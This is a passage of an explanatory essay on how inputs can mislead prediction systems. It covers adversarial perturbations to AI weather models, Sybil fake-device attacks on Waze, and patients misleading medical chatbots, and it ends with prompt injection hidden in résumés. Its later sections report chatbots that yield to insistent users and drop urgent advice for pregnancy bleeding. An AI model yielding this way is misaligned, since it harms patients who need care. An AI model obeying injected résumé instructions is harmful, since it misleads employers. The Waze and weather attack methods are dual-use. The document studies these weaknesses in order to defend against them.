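*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) provides the best independent check of the GenCast attack. The researchers were studying whether small changes to the atmosphere could prevent extreme rain, and used the attack as a comparison. They ran it on all 219 events from 2022 that met their definition of extreme rain. Their version was somewhat weaker than the original because they altered only temperature and wind, and only in one of the two input grids. It still removed 95% of the forecast rain on average, and took about 14 seconds per event.

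So the attack is reproducible, at least over a single 12-hour step. But the forecasts looked strange. The rain often vanished without increasing anywhere nearby, and the largest changes were high in the atmosphere, where they should have had a limited effect on this kind of rain. Ueyama and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits quirks of the model.

An experienced forecaster might notice such oddities, but a more careful attacker could probably avoid them. Ueyama and colleagues developed a method that guides GenCast's noise removal instead of altering a finished grid. At its strongest setting, it removed 85% of the rain with about a fifth as much distortion elsewhere, and some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, as is physically realistic. They intended the method as a step towards weather control, but its realism would also be useful to an attacker.

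### How much depends on knowing the model?

Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the attacker has white-box access to the model. This assumption is generous for most AI systems but reasonable for AI weather models, because developers have published the code and learned parameters of most leading ones. An attacker can download one and compute gradients in private.

A forecasting centre might still use a modified or unpublished model. The attacker would then have to design the changes on a public model and hope they also work on the centre's model. Ueyama and colleagues applied changes designed for GenCast to GraphCast. In the three cases they showed, rain decreased in India and Brazil, but not enough in Japan.

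More evidence comes from meteorologists using the same gradients to improve forecasts. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) describe earlier work in which they adjusted GraphCast's starting weather so that its forecast matched what happened. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. When they gave the same adjusted weather to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the improvement never exceeded 21%. Pangu-Weather should have benefited much more if the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the starting weather, so most of the effect seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

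Keeping a model private, or comparing its forecast with another model's, may therefore offer some protection, but Vonich and Hakim also found a way to make the adjustments carry over from one model to another. They accepted a change to the starting weather only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted GraphCast. The gap between the two models' improvements fell from 64% to 10%. They were looking for helpful changes, and harmful ones may behave differently, but an attacker with access to two models could try the same method.

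### From satellite readings to the grid

The more doubtful assumption is that a hacked satellite could change GenCast's input the way Imgrund and colleagues did. They altered the finished grid that GenCast receives, but a satellite sends raw readings, which a forecasting centre combines with many others before any model receives them. Their comparison with a single satellite depends on how much the false readings would still change the grid after that step.

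This step is called *data assimilation*. Weather stations, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites rarely measure the atmosphere exactly at the grid points, and their readings often disagree. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data. The centre starts with a recent forecast of the current weather, known as the *background*, and adjusts it to fit the new readings. At a single grid point, with background $x_b$ and nearby readings $y_k$, a simplified version is to choose the value $x$ that minimises

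$$J(x) = \frac{(x - x_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2} + \sum_k \frac{(x - y_k)^2}{\sigma_o^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are the expected errors of the background and the readings. The less reliable a source is, the less it counts.

Suppose there are ten readings near the point, all as reliable as the background. The best estimate is then the average of the background and the ten readings. If an attacker raises one reading by 1 °C, the estimate rises by only 0.09 °C. To raise the estimate by 0.5 °C, the attacker would need to raise that reading by 5.5 °C, which is larger than the noise and may fail the centre's checks for gross errors.

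Remote areas are more vulnerable because a false reading there may be the only one near a grid point, in which case it counts for half of the estimate. The next background forecast then contains part of the error, so an attacker who keeps sending the same false reading can move the estimate further with each update. If the forecast passed on errors unchanged, the estimate would be off by half of the false amount after the first update, three quarters after the second, and nearly all of it after a few more.

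Assimilation also limits the coordination that lets small changes have a large effect. It spreads the influence of each reading over the surrounding area, so the attacker can't freely raise one grid point and lower the next. In the earlier example of 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, suppose the inputs have to move in four blocks of 25. If positive and negative weights are mixed at random within each block, they mostly cancel, and the attacker's best result falls from 5 to roughly 1. An attack whose changes are already smooth would lose less.

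False readings can still affect a forecast after assimilation, though. In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), researchers gave an AI assimilation system a few artificial readings over the Tibetan Plateau that were 5 °C too warm or too cold. The system's temperature estimates shifted in the same direction as the errors, both at the locations of the readings and at nearby points without readings. The effects on the forecast weakened over ten days, but the warm and cold versions remained different. The errors were larger than noise, and the experiment wasn't an attack. However, the response was roughly proportional to the size of the change, so smaller errors would presumably have had smaller effects rather than none.

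An attacker who knew the assimilation system in detail could try to include it in the gradient calculation and search for false satellite readings directly. This is plausible because many forecasting centres already use methods that compute gradients through a weather model. Some researchers are also trying to forecast straight from raw observations, which would remove the assimilation step. But the attacks on GenCast and GraphCast both start from a finished grid. Until someone demonstrates a full attack, from one satellite's readings to a false forecast, the 0.1% figure is best treated as optimistic from the attacker's point of view.

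### WAAPO and the meaning of "smaller than noise"

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet with a method called WAAPO, also with white-box access and also by altering the finished grid. They chose an entire weather map $t_{\text{adv}}$ as the target and searched for the change $\delta$ to the starting weather $Z_0$ that minimises

$$\left\| \phi_T(Z_0 + \delta) - t_{\text{adv}} \right\|_2^2,$$

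where $\phi_T$ is the model's forecast for time $T$. In their main example, they asked for a 24-hour forecast that looked like the weather five days ahead. If the starting weather was Monday's, FourCastNet should predict Saturday's weather for Tuesday.

WAAPO limits its changes in four ways. It can alter only selected variables, and only within a selected region. These two limits are strict, because the method resets all other changes to zero after each step. It also adds a penalty if any value in the forecast becomes too extreme, and another if neighbouring values differ too sharply. These penalties only discourage violations, so the search can still produce an unrealistic value if that brings the forecast close enough to the target.

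Without any of these limits, the 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the false target than to the true weather. Changing only the temperature near the ground worked about as well. When Arif and colleagues also restricted the changes to part of South America, they altered the forecast there but could not make it match the target. They suspect that FourCastNet mixes information from neighbouring regions, which dilutes a local change. The results are mostly maps of individual examples, with no success rate over many dates, so the method's reliability is unclear.

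Arif and colleagues describe their perturbations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. They are smaller in total, but both attacks are larger than the noise at the points they alter. The total size of the temperature-only attack is 0.565 times that of the noise, and the ratio for the regional attack is 0.105. The noise affects all 20 variables everywhere, whereas the temperature-only attack affects one, so the attack is about $0.565 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.5$ times as large as the noise in the values it alters. The South American region covers about 6% of the grid, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 2 if only temperature changes there.

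This makes WAAPO weaker evidence than the GenCast study for the claim that noise-sized changes are enough. It doesn't refute WAAPO, since a forecaster may well overlook a smooth change of that size. WAAPO can also change the temperature while leaving wind and pressure unchanged. These variables are related in the real atmosphere, so a mismatch between them could reveal the change, but the ratios don't account for this.

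In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep changes inconspicuous by splitting the weather data into patterns at different scales of space and time and limiting how much the attack could alter each one. An attack that is small by one measure may still stand out by another.

### Is the model wrong, or is the weather just sensitive?

Small differences in the real atmosphere can grow into large ones, so a weather model that gives a very different forecast after a small change to its input may be responding correctly to false data, like the demand forecaster given a false temperature.

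The evidence points to a mixture. The vanishing rain in GenCast and the poor transfer from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather suggest that gradients find weaknesses specific to one model. But gradient methods are much older than AI forecasting. Vonich and Hakim describe how meteorologists in the 1990s used gradients of physics-based models to find the small changes in starting conditions that most reduced the error of a 48-hour forecast. An attacker could presumably have used the same gradients to increase the error.

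Physics-based models may be harder to manipulate in one respect. Ueyama and colleagues point out that these models need starting conditions in which variables such as wind and pressure are in balance, and that changes upsetting this balance may die away quickly. They left a test on such a model for future work, so it isn't clear how much safer physics-based models are.

Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the underlying data, partly because nobody had built a weather model that provably resisted these attacks. Nevertheless, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced a set of AI global forecast models in late 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026).

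Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) are less alarmed. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme, they write that nobody has observed such attacks on working forecast systems, and that an attacker would need substantial expertise and sustained effort. Attackers would probably need the expertise more to get into the data than to do the calculations, which took Ueyama and colleagues only seconds per event. Mahendran and colleagues recommend training models on examples of attacks, watching for anomalies and hiring people to attack the system as a test. Only the first of these changes the model itself, and no weather model shown to withstand the GenCast attack seems to have appeared in 2026.

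## How can fake devices outvote real ones?

When a weather centre combines many nearby readings, a single false one barely moves the estimate. Averages and majority votes protect many systems this way, but only if an attacker can't add readings. Many services now make predictions using data from strangers' phones, and an attacker can add a hundred phones much more easily than a hundred weather stations, which would be expensive to build.

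Navigation apps are the main example. Google Maps and Waze, which Google bought in 2013, collect GPS positions from phones on the road, work out how fast traffic is moving, and predict how long each route will take. If traffic on a road slows, the app sends drivers another way. The server receives only a list of accounts and how quickly their positions are changing, with no direct view of the road.

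In a *Sybil attack*, one person poses as many participants. Suppose $n$ real phones report a speed $v$, and the attacker adds $m$ fake ones that report a speed $u$. The average is

$$\frac{nv + mu}{n + m},$$

which moves closer to $u$ with every fake phone. The median resists for longer, but it switches to the attacker's value as soon as $m$ exceeds $n$. Counting reports is therefore only safe if each extra report costs the attacker something.

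Security Affairs reported that Simon Weckert, a German artist, made Google Maps show a traffic jam by walking with 99 second-hand phones in a handcart. The same can be done without the phones by using *Sybil devices*, which are programs that each present themselves to a server as a separate real device.

### The Waze experiments

The most detailed study is *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015; presented at a conference in 2016). They began with emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone, including its GPS. A laptop could run only about ten at once, so they worked out how the app communicates with Waze's server and replaced each emulator with a short script. A single server could then run 1,000 virtual cars using 2% of its processor capacity. An earlier study, *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), had attacked Waze with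 up to 15 emulated phones.

The researchers experimented on the live Waze service, so they could have diverted real drivers. To avoid this, they chose remote roads, worked between 2 and 5 in the morning, and kept scanning for other Waze users for miles around. They stopped two tests when someone appeared. They couldn't detect drivers who had set themselves to "invisible" in the app, but they thought such drivers were rare. They ran congestion tests only where drivers had plenty of other local routes. Their university's ethics board reviewed the plan and classed the study as exempt, and they reported their findings to Google.

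On an empty road, one slow virtual car was enough to create a traffic jam on the map. Waze showed congestion when the car's speed fell below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, 20 mph on a local road and 15 mph on a residential street. The researchers got the same result on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia. If no other car passed, the false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes.

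This is less surprising than it sounds, because a server with only one report has nothing to compare it with. To find out what happens when reports conflict, the researchers sent slow and fast virtual cars past the same point together and varied the numbers in each group. The speed on the map wasn't a simple average. They inferred that Waze was using something close to

$$S = \frac{S_{\max}\cdot\max(N_s, N_f) + S_{\text{avg}}\cdot\min(N_s, N_f)}{N_s + N_f}.$$

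Here $N_s$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of slow and fast cars, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average speed of all of them. $S_{\max}$ is the speed of the larger group, even if that group is slower. The formula therefore gives the smaller group's speed a weight equal to the square of its share, so a group with 40% of the cars gets 16% of the weight.

As an illustration, take three real cars on a highway at 60 mph. An attacker adds two fake cars at 10 mph. The average speed is 40, and the formula gives

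$$S = \frac{60 \times 3 + 40 \times 2}{5} = 52 \text{ mph},$$

so the map shows no jam. With four fake cars, the average is about 31.4, the slow group is now the larger one, and

$$S = \frac{10 \times 4 + 31.4 \times 3}{7} \approx 19 \text{ mph},$$

far below the threshold of 40.

A simple average would have given 40 mph in the first case and 31 in the second. Waze's rule protected real drivers better than averaging while they were in the majority, and worse once they weren't. The rule is a sensible way to ignore one odd vehicle, such as a car that has pulled over, but it helps an attacker who can add vehicles at will. The researchers inferred the formula from outside Waze, and it describes the system as it was at the time.

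They also tested whether a false jam would stay on the map when other cars reported normal speeds. For 50 minutes, three virtual cars drove slowly through an area, returning every ten minutes, while two others drove through at normal speed, as honest drivers would. The jam stayed on the map throughout. All five cars were fake, so the test shows how the server handled conflicting reports but not how well the attack would work in heavy traffic. An attacker on a busy highway might need hundreds of virtual cars, but one computer can run that many. In another test, 1,000 virtual cars, all run from a single internet address, crawled along an empty Texas highway for an hour. The jam appeared within five minutes and stayed.

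False reports of accidents worked too. Waze removed an accident from the map after two drivers in a row reported that it wasn't there, but an attacker could use other fake accounts to confirm the accident. The false accidents also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, although the false congestion did not.

### Records of physical meetings

The obvious defence is to check that each account belongs to a real phone. *Ghost Riders*, a later version of the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, explains why this is difficult. Attackers can receive verification texts through temporary phone numbers, pay people to solve puzzles meant to stop bots, and invent serial numbers. When Waze disguised the messages between its app and its server, the researchers decoded them within a day. Attestation could make phones harder to imitate, but it would accept all 99 phones in Weckert's handcart because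 they were real.

The researchers proposed recording which phones had physically met, instead of checking phones one at a time. When two phones report being close together, the server sends one of them a random string to broadcast as the name of a WiFi network, and the other phone must report the name it detects. A correct answer creates a *co-location record* linking the two phones. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

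Over time, these records form a network. Real drivers keep passing one another, so their phones acquire many links. A script has no radio, so it can't link to passing phones. The attacker can link fake devices to one another at will, but has to take a physical phone out on the road to link them to honest drivers. The number of links to honest drivers therefore depends on how much the attacker drives and how many phones they have, not on how many fake devices they create.

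An algorithm called SybilRank uses this bottleneck. It starts from a few trusted points, such as the WiFi networks of known hotels, and calculates where short random walks along the links are likely to end. Few walks cross into the attacker's part of the network, so the devices there get low scores.

The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 drivers and 1,000 fake devices. They measured how often the algorithm ranked a random fake device as less trustworthy than a random driver. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. When only one of the attacker's phones met real drivers, the score stayed above 0.98 even with 50,000 links to them. The attacker needed about 500 phones to bring the score down to 0.5.

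That estimate may be too high. The simulations assume a separate physical phone for each account that meets real drivers, but it isn't clear that the WiFi check enforces this. One phone could presumably receive the random string and pass it to software running many other accounts. Waze might then notice hundreds of accounts that always meet the same people, but the researchers didn't test this. They also simulated the meetings and don't expect their figures to match Waze's exactly.

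The defence is also weaker against small groups of fake devices. It scored 0.99 with 100 devices and 0.90 with 20. Four were enough to create the jam in the earlier example, so on a quiet road an attacker may not need a group large enough to detect easily.

The defense would disadvantage some honest users. New drivers have no records yet, and others may refuse to let the app use WiFi. Wang and colleagues suggest giving both groups' reports less weight, though for new drivers this would end once their first trip has produced some links. But a driver on an empty rural road has few chances to meet other users, and may also be the only person who can contradict a false report of a traffic jam there.

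The check would also reduce drivers' privacy, because the company would have a lasting record of who had been near whom. However, the random strings don't identify anyone to other drivers, and phones would need to repeat the check only every few months. The same study showed that fake devices could follow individual drivers through Waze, in tests that targeted the researchers' own devices. Most of the changes Waze made afterwards addressed this tracking by reducing how much location data the app shared.

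### Fake passengers and trained attackers

An attacker can also mislead a navigation service without reporting any traffic. *PRADA* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024) studied false demand, in which fake users ask for directions but never make the trip. A service that spreads drivers over several routes has to plan for everyone who asks, so if it expects one road to fill up, it sends some drivers along another.

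In their model, a road that takes time $t$ when empty takes

$$t\left(1 + 0.4\left(\frac{x}{50}\right)^2\right)$$

when $x$ vehicles use it, so 50 vehicles make the trip 40% longer. The attacker wants more real drivers on a particular road, perhaps because a restaurant there has paid for them. To achieve this, the attacker requests trips that would use the alternative roads. The alternatives then look slow, and the service moves real drivers to the target.

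Yang and colleagues tried this on a simplified map of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 40 real users. Without the attack, the service would send 12 of them down the target road. Fewer than 35 well-chosen fake requests, nearly one for every real user, raised this to 20. The same number of requests spread evenly or at random had less effect. However, the attacker in the model knows how the service chooses routes, and the attack could take far more requests in a large city.

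As a defence, they limit how much a recommendation can differ from what the same user received before. If the service used to recommend route $i$ with probability $p_i^o$ and now recommends it with probability $p_i$, the new advice must satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_i^o} \le T.$$

A small $T$ leaves the attacker little room, but it also keeps drivers on their usual road when that road really is blocked.

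A detector that can tell attacks from ordinary congestion would avoid this trade-off, but an attacker can adapt to any fixed detector. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) therefore trained an attacker and a detector against each other in a traffic simulation.

The attacker adds false delays to the travel times that drivers see, aiming to increase the total travel time of all drivers. At each step, the detector sees the altered times from that step and the last few, and decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false one carries a penalty. In each round, the researchers trained a new attacker against the existing detectors, and then a new detector against the existing attackers. They repeated this until neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.

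The tests used two artificial road networks and the Sioux Falls network, which has 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Against the strongest trained attacker, the detector held the increase in total travel time to 35% and 24% on the artificial networks and 38% on the Sioux Falls network. These results were 4%, 34% and 14% better than those of the best alternative defence.

A 38% increase would still be bad for a city, though the simulated attacker is unusually powerful because it can see every vehicle and alter the reported delay on any road. Other assumptions favour the detector. Stopping a real attack would require switching to historical averages or trusted road sensors, which takes time and makes directions less accurate. The number of vehicles making each trip also varied by only 0.05% between simulations. Real traffic varies more because of events such as accidents and football matches,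 so a detector on real roads would probably raise many more false alarms.

Cars that send their positions directly to one another face a similar problem. Digital signatures don't solve it, because an authorised sender can still sign a false position (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026, *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*). Some detectors flag cars that follow suspiciously similar paths, but real cars in the same lane do this too, which causes false alarms. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026) report cutting these false alarms by about 72% in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*. A more careful attacker could copy the movements of real cars, and one of the four test cases in *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) is an attack of this kind.

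### What mapping services say they do

Waze's *Terms of Use* forbid fake accounts and deliberately false reports, but they also say that Waze rarely monitors content and doesn't guarantee that its traffic information is accurate. Waze does seem to block some accounts automatically. In the Waze forum thread *Reporting blocked*, a driver who covered at least 200 miles a day asked why they could no longer send reports. The reply suggested that other users might have flagged the reports as false, or that the driver had sent too many. If such flags can trigger a block, an attacker with many accounts might be able to get honest drivers blocked.

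According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, live traffic information draws on phones' GPS positions, routes and sensors such as barometers. Google says it deletes this data after processing and doesn't associate map updates with a user's account or device. This protects privacy but could make it harder to learn over time which devices to trust. The page doesn't describe any check for fake phones, though Google may have checks that it keeps secret, since publishing them would help attackers.

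Google is more open about fake reviews and false business details. According to PPC Land's *Google Maps uses Gemini to stop fake edits*, Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 and blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits. Those figures don't cover false traffic speeds.

People falsify phone locations for money. Police in Shanghai arrested 60 suspects in a crackdown on ride-hailing drivers who used software to inflate fares and fake their positions, according to Sixth Tone's *Fare Play* (2025). These drivers wanted higher fares, so the arrests aren't evidence that anyone has profited from a false traffic jam.

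The Chinese mapping service Amap counts real journeys and repeat visits in its restaurant ranking, and weights them by each user's credit score, the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 reported. This makes fake accounts less useful, because an attacker would need many accounts with good credit. The same rule would work less well for traffic, because a phone measures a car's speed equally well whatever the phone owner's credit score, and on a quiet road the service may have no other phone to use.

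## How can a user's statements mislead the model behind a chatbot?

A phone can measure a car's speed without asking the driver, but a chatbot that interviews a patient has to ask for its information. It chooses a question, interprets the reply and writes the result into a record. The model behind the chatbot, or another model, then uses that record to make a prediction, such as the treatment recommendation in the imaginary clinic. The chatbot is therefore a measuring instrument, and it can give a false reading because it is faulty or because the user misleads it.

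Chatbots commonly make errors even when users are honest. One error is to stop asking questions too early. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms that patients revealed in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models stuck to asking only 33.5% of the time, and often recommended care before they knew enough. A chatbot can also record answers that nobody gave. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) had psychiatrists play patients in text interviews with two versions of a Google model. The ordinary version invented details in 5 of 60 interviews and a specially trained version in 1 of 60, too small a difference to show that the training helped. These errors included recording that a patient had denied a symptom that was never discussed.

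A chatbot, unlike a thermometer, chooses its next question based on the user's earlier answers. One false answer can therefore keep it from asking the question that would have exposed the lie.

### Four kinds of misleading statement

Suppose a patient at the clinic wants a particular drug. The patient could invent a symptom, which is *fabrication*, or leave out an allergy that would rule the drug out, which is *withholding*. Either way, the record is wrong. The patient could also answer every question truthfully and then argue with the result until the model changes it, which is *pressure*. Or the patient could type a sentence that orders the model to approve the request. If the model obeys, this is *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

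Real statements can mix these kinds. "Please, I can't sleep for the pain" is an appeal for sympathy and, if true, also a medical fact, so a model that ignored every appeal would miss some evidence. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional stories sway rule-based decisions, left out some immigration rules because a moving story could be valid grounds for an exception.

### Lies and omissions in 7,225 consultations

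*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) directly compared fabrication with withholding. The researchers used 85 cases written for exams in which medical students interview actors. One language model played the patient, and five others took turns as the doctor, who could ask questions for up to 20 turns before naming a diagnosis. The patient behaved in 17 ways: one cooperative, ten with a single difficulty such as rambling or impatience, and six combining two difficulties. For each case, a language model wrote a script of what to invent or hide, and the researchers reviewed it. The study produced 7,225 conversations in total.

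The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Model | Cooperative patient | Fabricating | Withholding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 49.4 | 63.5 | 32.9 |

The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22 percentage points when patients fabricated information and 10 points when they withheld it. Of the ten difficulties tested individually, only fabrication lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount in all five models. Being good at diagnosis gave little protection. Gemini was the most accurate model with honest patients, but fabrication lowered its accuracy the most, and it fell behind GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points when patients occasionally contradicted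 themselves, so the large drops apply to determined liars rather than people who are slightly confused.

A false answer can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a doctor is choosing between the patient's real illness and one alternative, which start out equally likely. The patient gives three honest answers, each twice as likely under the real illness as under the alternative. The odds are then $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ to 1 in favour of the real illness. If the patient withholds one answer, the odds fall to 4 to 1. If the patient instead replaces it with a lie that is twice as likely under the alternative, they fall to $2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ to 1. The lie does as much harm as two omissions because it removes an honest answer and also adds evidence for the wrong illness.

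### What more questions can fix

When a user withholds a fact, the model could still uncover it by asking questions. In one case, a patient with haemophilia hid a history of bruising, swollen joints and affected relatives. The models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given what they had been told, but better questions could have changed the diagnosis.

The two models that asked the most questions, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, recovered more of the key facts. When the patient both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, the share they collected fell by 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with 16 to 18 for Claude and Gemini, which asked far fewer questions. The psychiatric interviews also suggest that asking more questions helps. The psychiatrists who played patients for Schmidgall and colleagues revealed crucial facts only after the chatbot had built some rapport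 and asked the right questions. The trained version took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the ordinary one, and independent psychiatrists rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate 68% of the time, compared with 33%. The training may also have improved its reasoning, so the extra questions may not explain the whole difference.

But the benefit has limits. When the patient in MedDialBench only withheld facts, DeepSeek lost more accuracy than Claude, although it asked about twice as many questions. The scripts also partly determine the result. In the one withholding script Luo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient reveals the hidden facts once the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and offers reassurance. Someone hiding an allergy to get a drug might never reveal it.

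Asking more questions helps much less against fabrication, because the same unreliable patient answers them. When patients fabricated, the doctors still collected almost as many of the key facts as before (the share fell by about 6 points), but the false information led them to the wrong conclusion. Luo and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come from outside the conversation, for example from laboratory results or health records.

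A model can still reach the right answer despite a user's lie if it asks the right question. One simulated patient had a dangerous reaction to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, but invented a headache and a stiff neck, which suggested meningitis. Claude asked about medicines, learned of the haloperidol and made the right diagnosis. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medicines. Claude asked the fewest questions on average, so the choice of question mattered more in this case than the number. The question worked because the patient hadn't lied about the medicine, but a better-informed liar would have lied about that too.

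### Lying and withholding together

Luo and colleagues also tested whether two behaviours do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Claude's accuracy under fabrication was 55.3/77.6, or 71%, of its accuracy with cooperative patients. Under withholding it was 68.2/77.6, or 88%. If the two effects were independent, its accuracy with a patient who did both would be

$$77.6 \times \frac{55.3}{77.6} \times \frac{68.2}{77.6} \approx 48.6\%.$$

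It was actually 29.4%. The *observed-to-expected ratio* is therefore $29.4/48.6 \approx 0.60$, where anything below 1 means that the combination did extra harm.

The average ratio for this pair across the five models was 0.81, but the models varied widely. Gemini's expected accuracy was 50.7% and its observed accuracy was 52.9%, a ratio of 1.04, so the pair caused no extra harm. Each model's ratio is a rough estimate because there were only 85 cases. The overall pattern is more convincing because the three pairs that included fabrication averaged between 0.70 and 0.81, while the three that didn't averaged between 0.97 and 1.09.

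In one case, the patient had a harmless condition in which moving the head causes brief dizziness. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only fabricated details, and also when the patient only withheld them. When the patient did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". The patient had stretched a three-minute episode to 10 or 15 minutes and left out the details that would have corrected the story. The same thing happens in the example with the odds. One lie leaves them at 2 to 1 and one omission leaves them at 4 to 1, but with one of each they are $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which means the odds are even.

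Luo and colleagues counted any wrong diagnosis, whether or not it would have served the patient. These experiments are therefore better evidence that a liar can make a diagnosis unreliable than that a liar can get the diagnosis they want. Claude Opus 4.5 also simulated all the patients, and another language model judged whether each diagnosis was correct, although a second judge mostly agreed with it.

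### Pressure without new facts

A patient may mislead a model without lying, just by insisting on a wrong diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases and asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without mentioning any new symptoms. By the end, the models had switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%.

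The patient's way of arguing made a large difference. Patients who said their case was rare and that doctors had long dismissed them persuaded the model 43.0% of the time. Patients who expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative still changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, so the models were often reacting to the disagreement itself. When patients suggested a disease that the researchers had made up, Google's Gemma 3 accepted it in half of the conversations, its medically trained relative MedGemma in about a quarter, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

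A model shouldn't ignore disagreement, because patients know things about themselves that aren't in the record. These figures cover only patients who were wrong, and a model that gives way easily would gain accuracy when the patient is right. But the patients in this experiment offered no reasons relevant to the case, and giving way to them lowered accuracy on exam-style questions by 11 to 32 points when their belief was wrong but close to the truth. The rates probably won't carry over exactly to other settings, since *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that the type of medical question also affects how readily models yield.

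Chatbots in actual use have the same weakness. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health services on WhatsApp: one for children's hearing in South Africa, one for women with diabetes in Kenya, and one that screens people in India for a breathing programme. They ran the first two on ChatGPT and MedGemma, and the third on Claude and MedGemma. A language model played users based on the real ones, in their languages, for up to ten turns per conversation. The tests included more than 5,000 turns over two to four rounds, and the teams fixed problems between rounds.

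The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but backed down when the user played down the symptoms. One told a woman who was 18 weeks pregnant that light bleeding after sex was usually not a problem if it had stopped quickly. Another agreed that reduced movement of the baby at 32 weeks could be normal. Both cases needed urgent care. In Kenya, before the fixes, the chatbot kept its advice in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which users played down their symptoms. After the fixes, both the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions did so in all 9. In one conversation, the chatbot kept its advice through six different arguments in a row.

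Some of these users said that the bleeding had stopped or that they weren't in pain, so Mittal and colleagues aren't quite right to describe them as adding no new clinical information. These claims didn't remove the need for care, so the chatbots were still wrong to back down. But the test combines pressure with reassuring statements that might be false.

Some failures came from the software around the language model, though in a transcript they look just like bad judgement by the model. In Kenya, this software could end a session when the user said "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. In another conversation, the software had closed the session after referring an earlier concern to a clinician. When the user then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, her message went to a menu instead of the chatbot or a person.

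The improvement in Kenya shows that developers can fix failures they know about. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot would resist an argument nobody had tried. The test used only nine scenarios, and a software error in the first three rounds let details from one conversation leak into the next, which makes the early result less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the users and judged the replies. The repaired South African chatbot still fell short in a conversation about a child who might have meningitis. It refused seven times to agree that waiting until morning was safe, but never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

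Complaints are unlikely to reveal this problem, because a user who wants reassurance will be pleased to get it. A company that trained its chatbot on those users' ratings could make it yield to users even more.

### Hiring, refunds, insurance and loans

Hiring offers rare evidence of what people do when they have something to gain. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a computer can read but a person can't see. They found it in 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained data, such as extra skills or invented experience, but no instructions. Their figures imply that about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction.

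The researchers call all of this prompt injection, but most of it is closer to fabrication. It also predates language-model screening. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in one of their two datasets already contained hidden text, presumably to fool keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. These figures exclude lies in visible text, which are probably far more common, and don't show whether the hidden text got anyone a job.

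*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments in which applicants could move up a language model's ranking by adding self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications. The text worked best when the applicants were similar in quality and few of them used it. When their quality varied more, the text helped less, but it occasionally put a weaker applicant above a stronger one.

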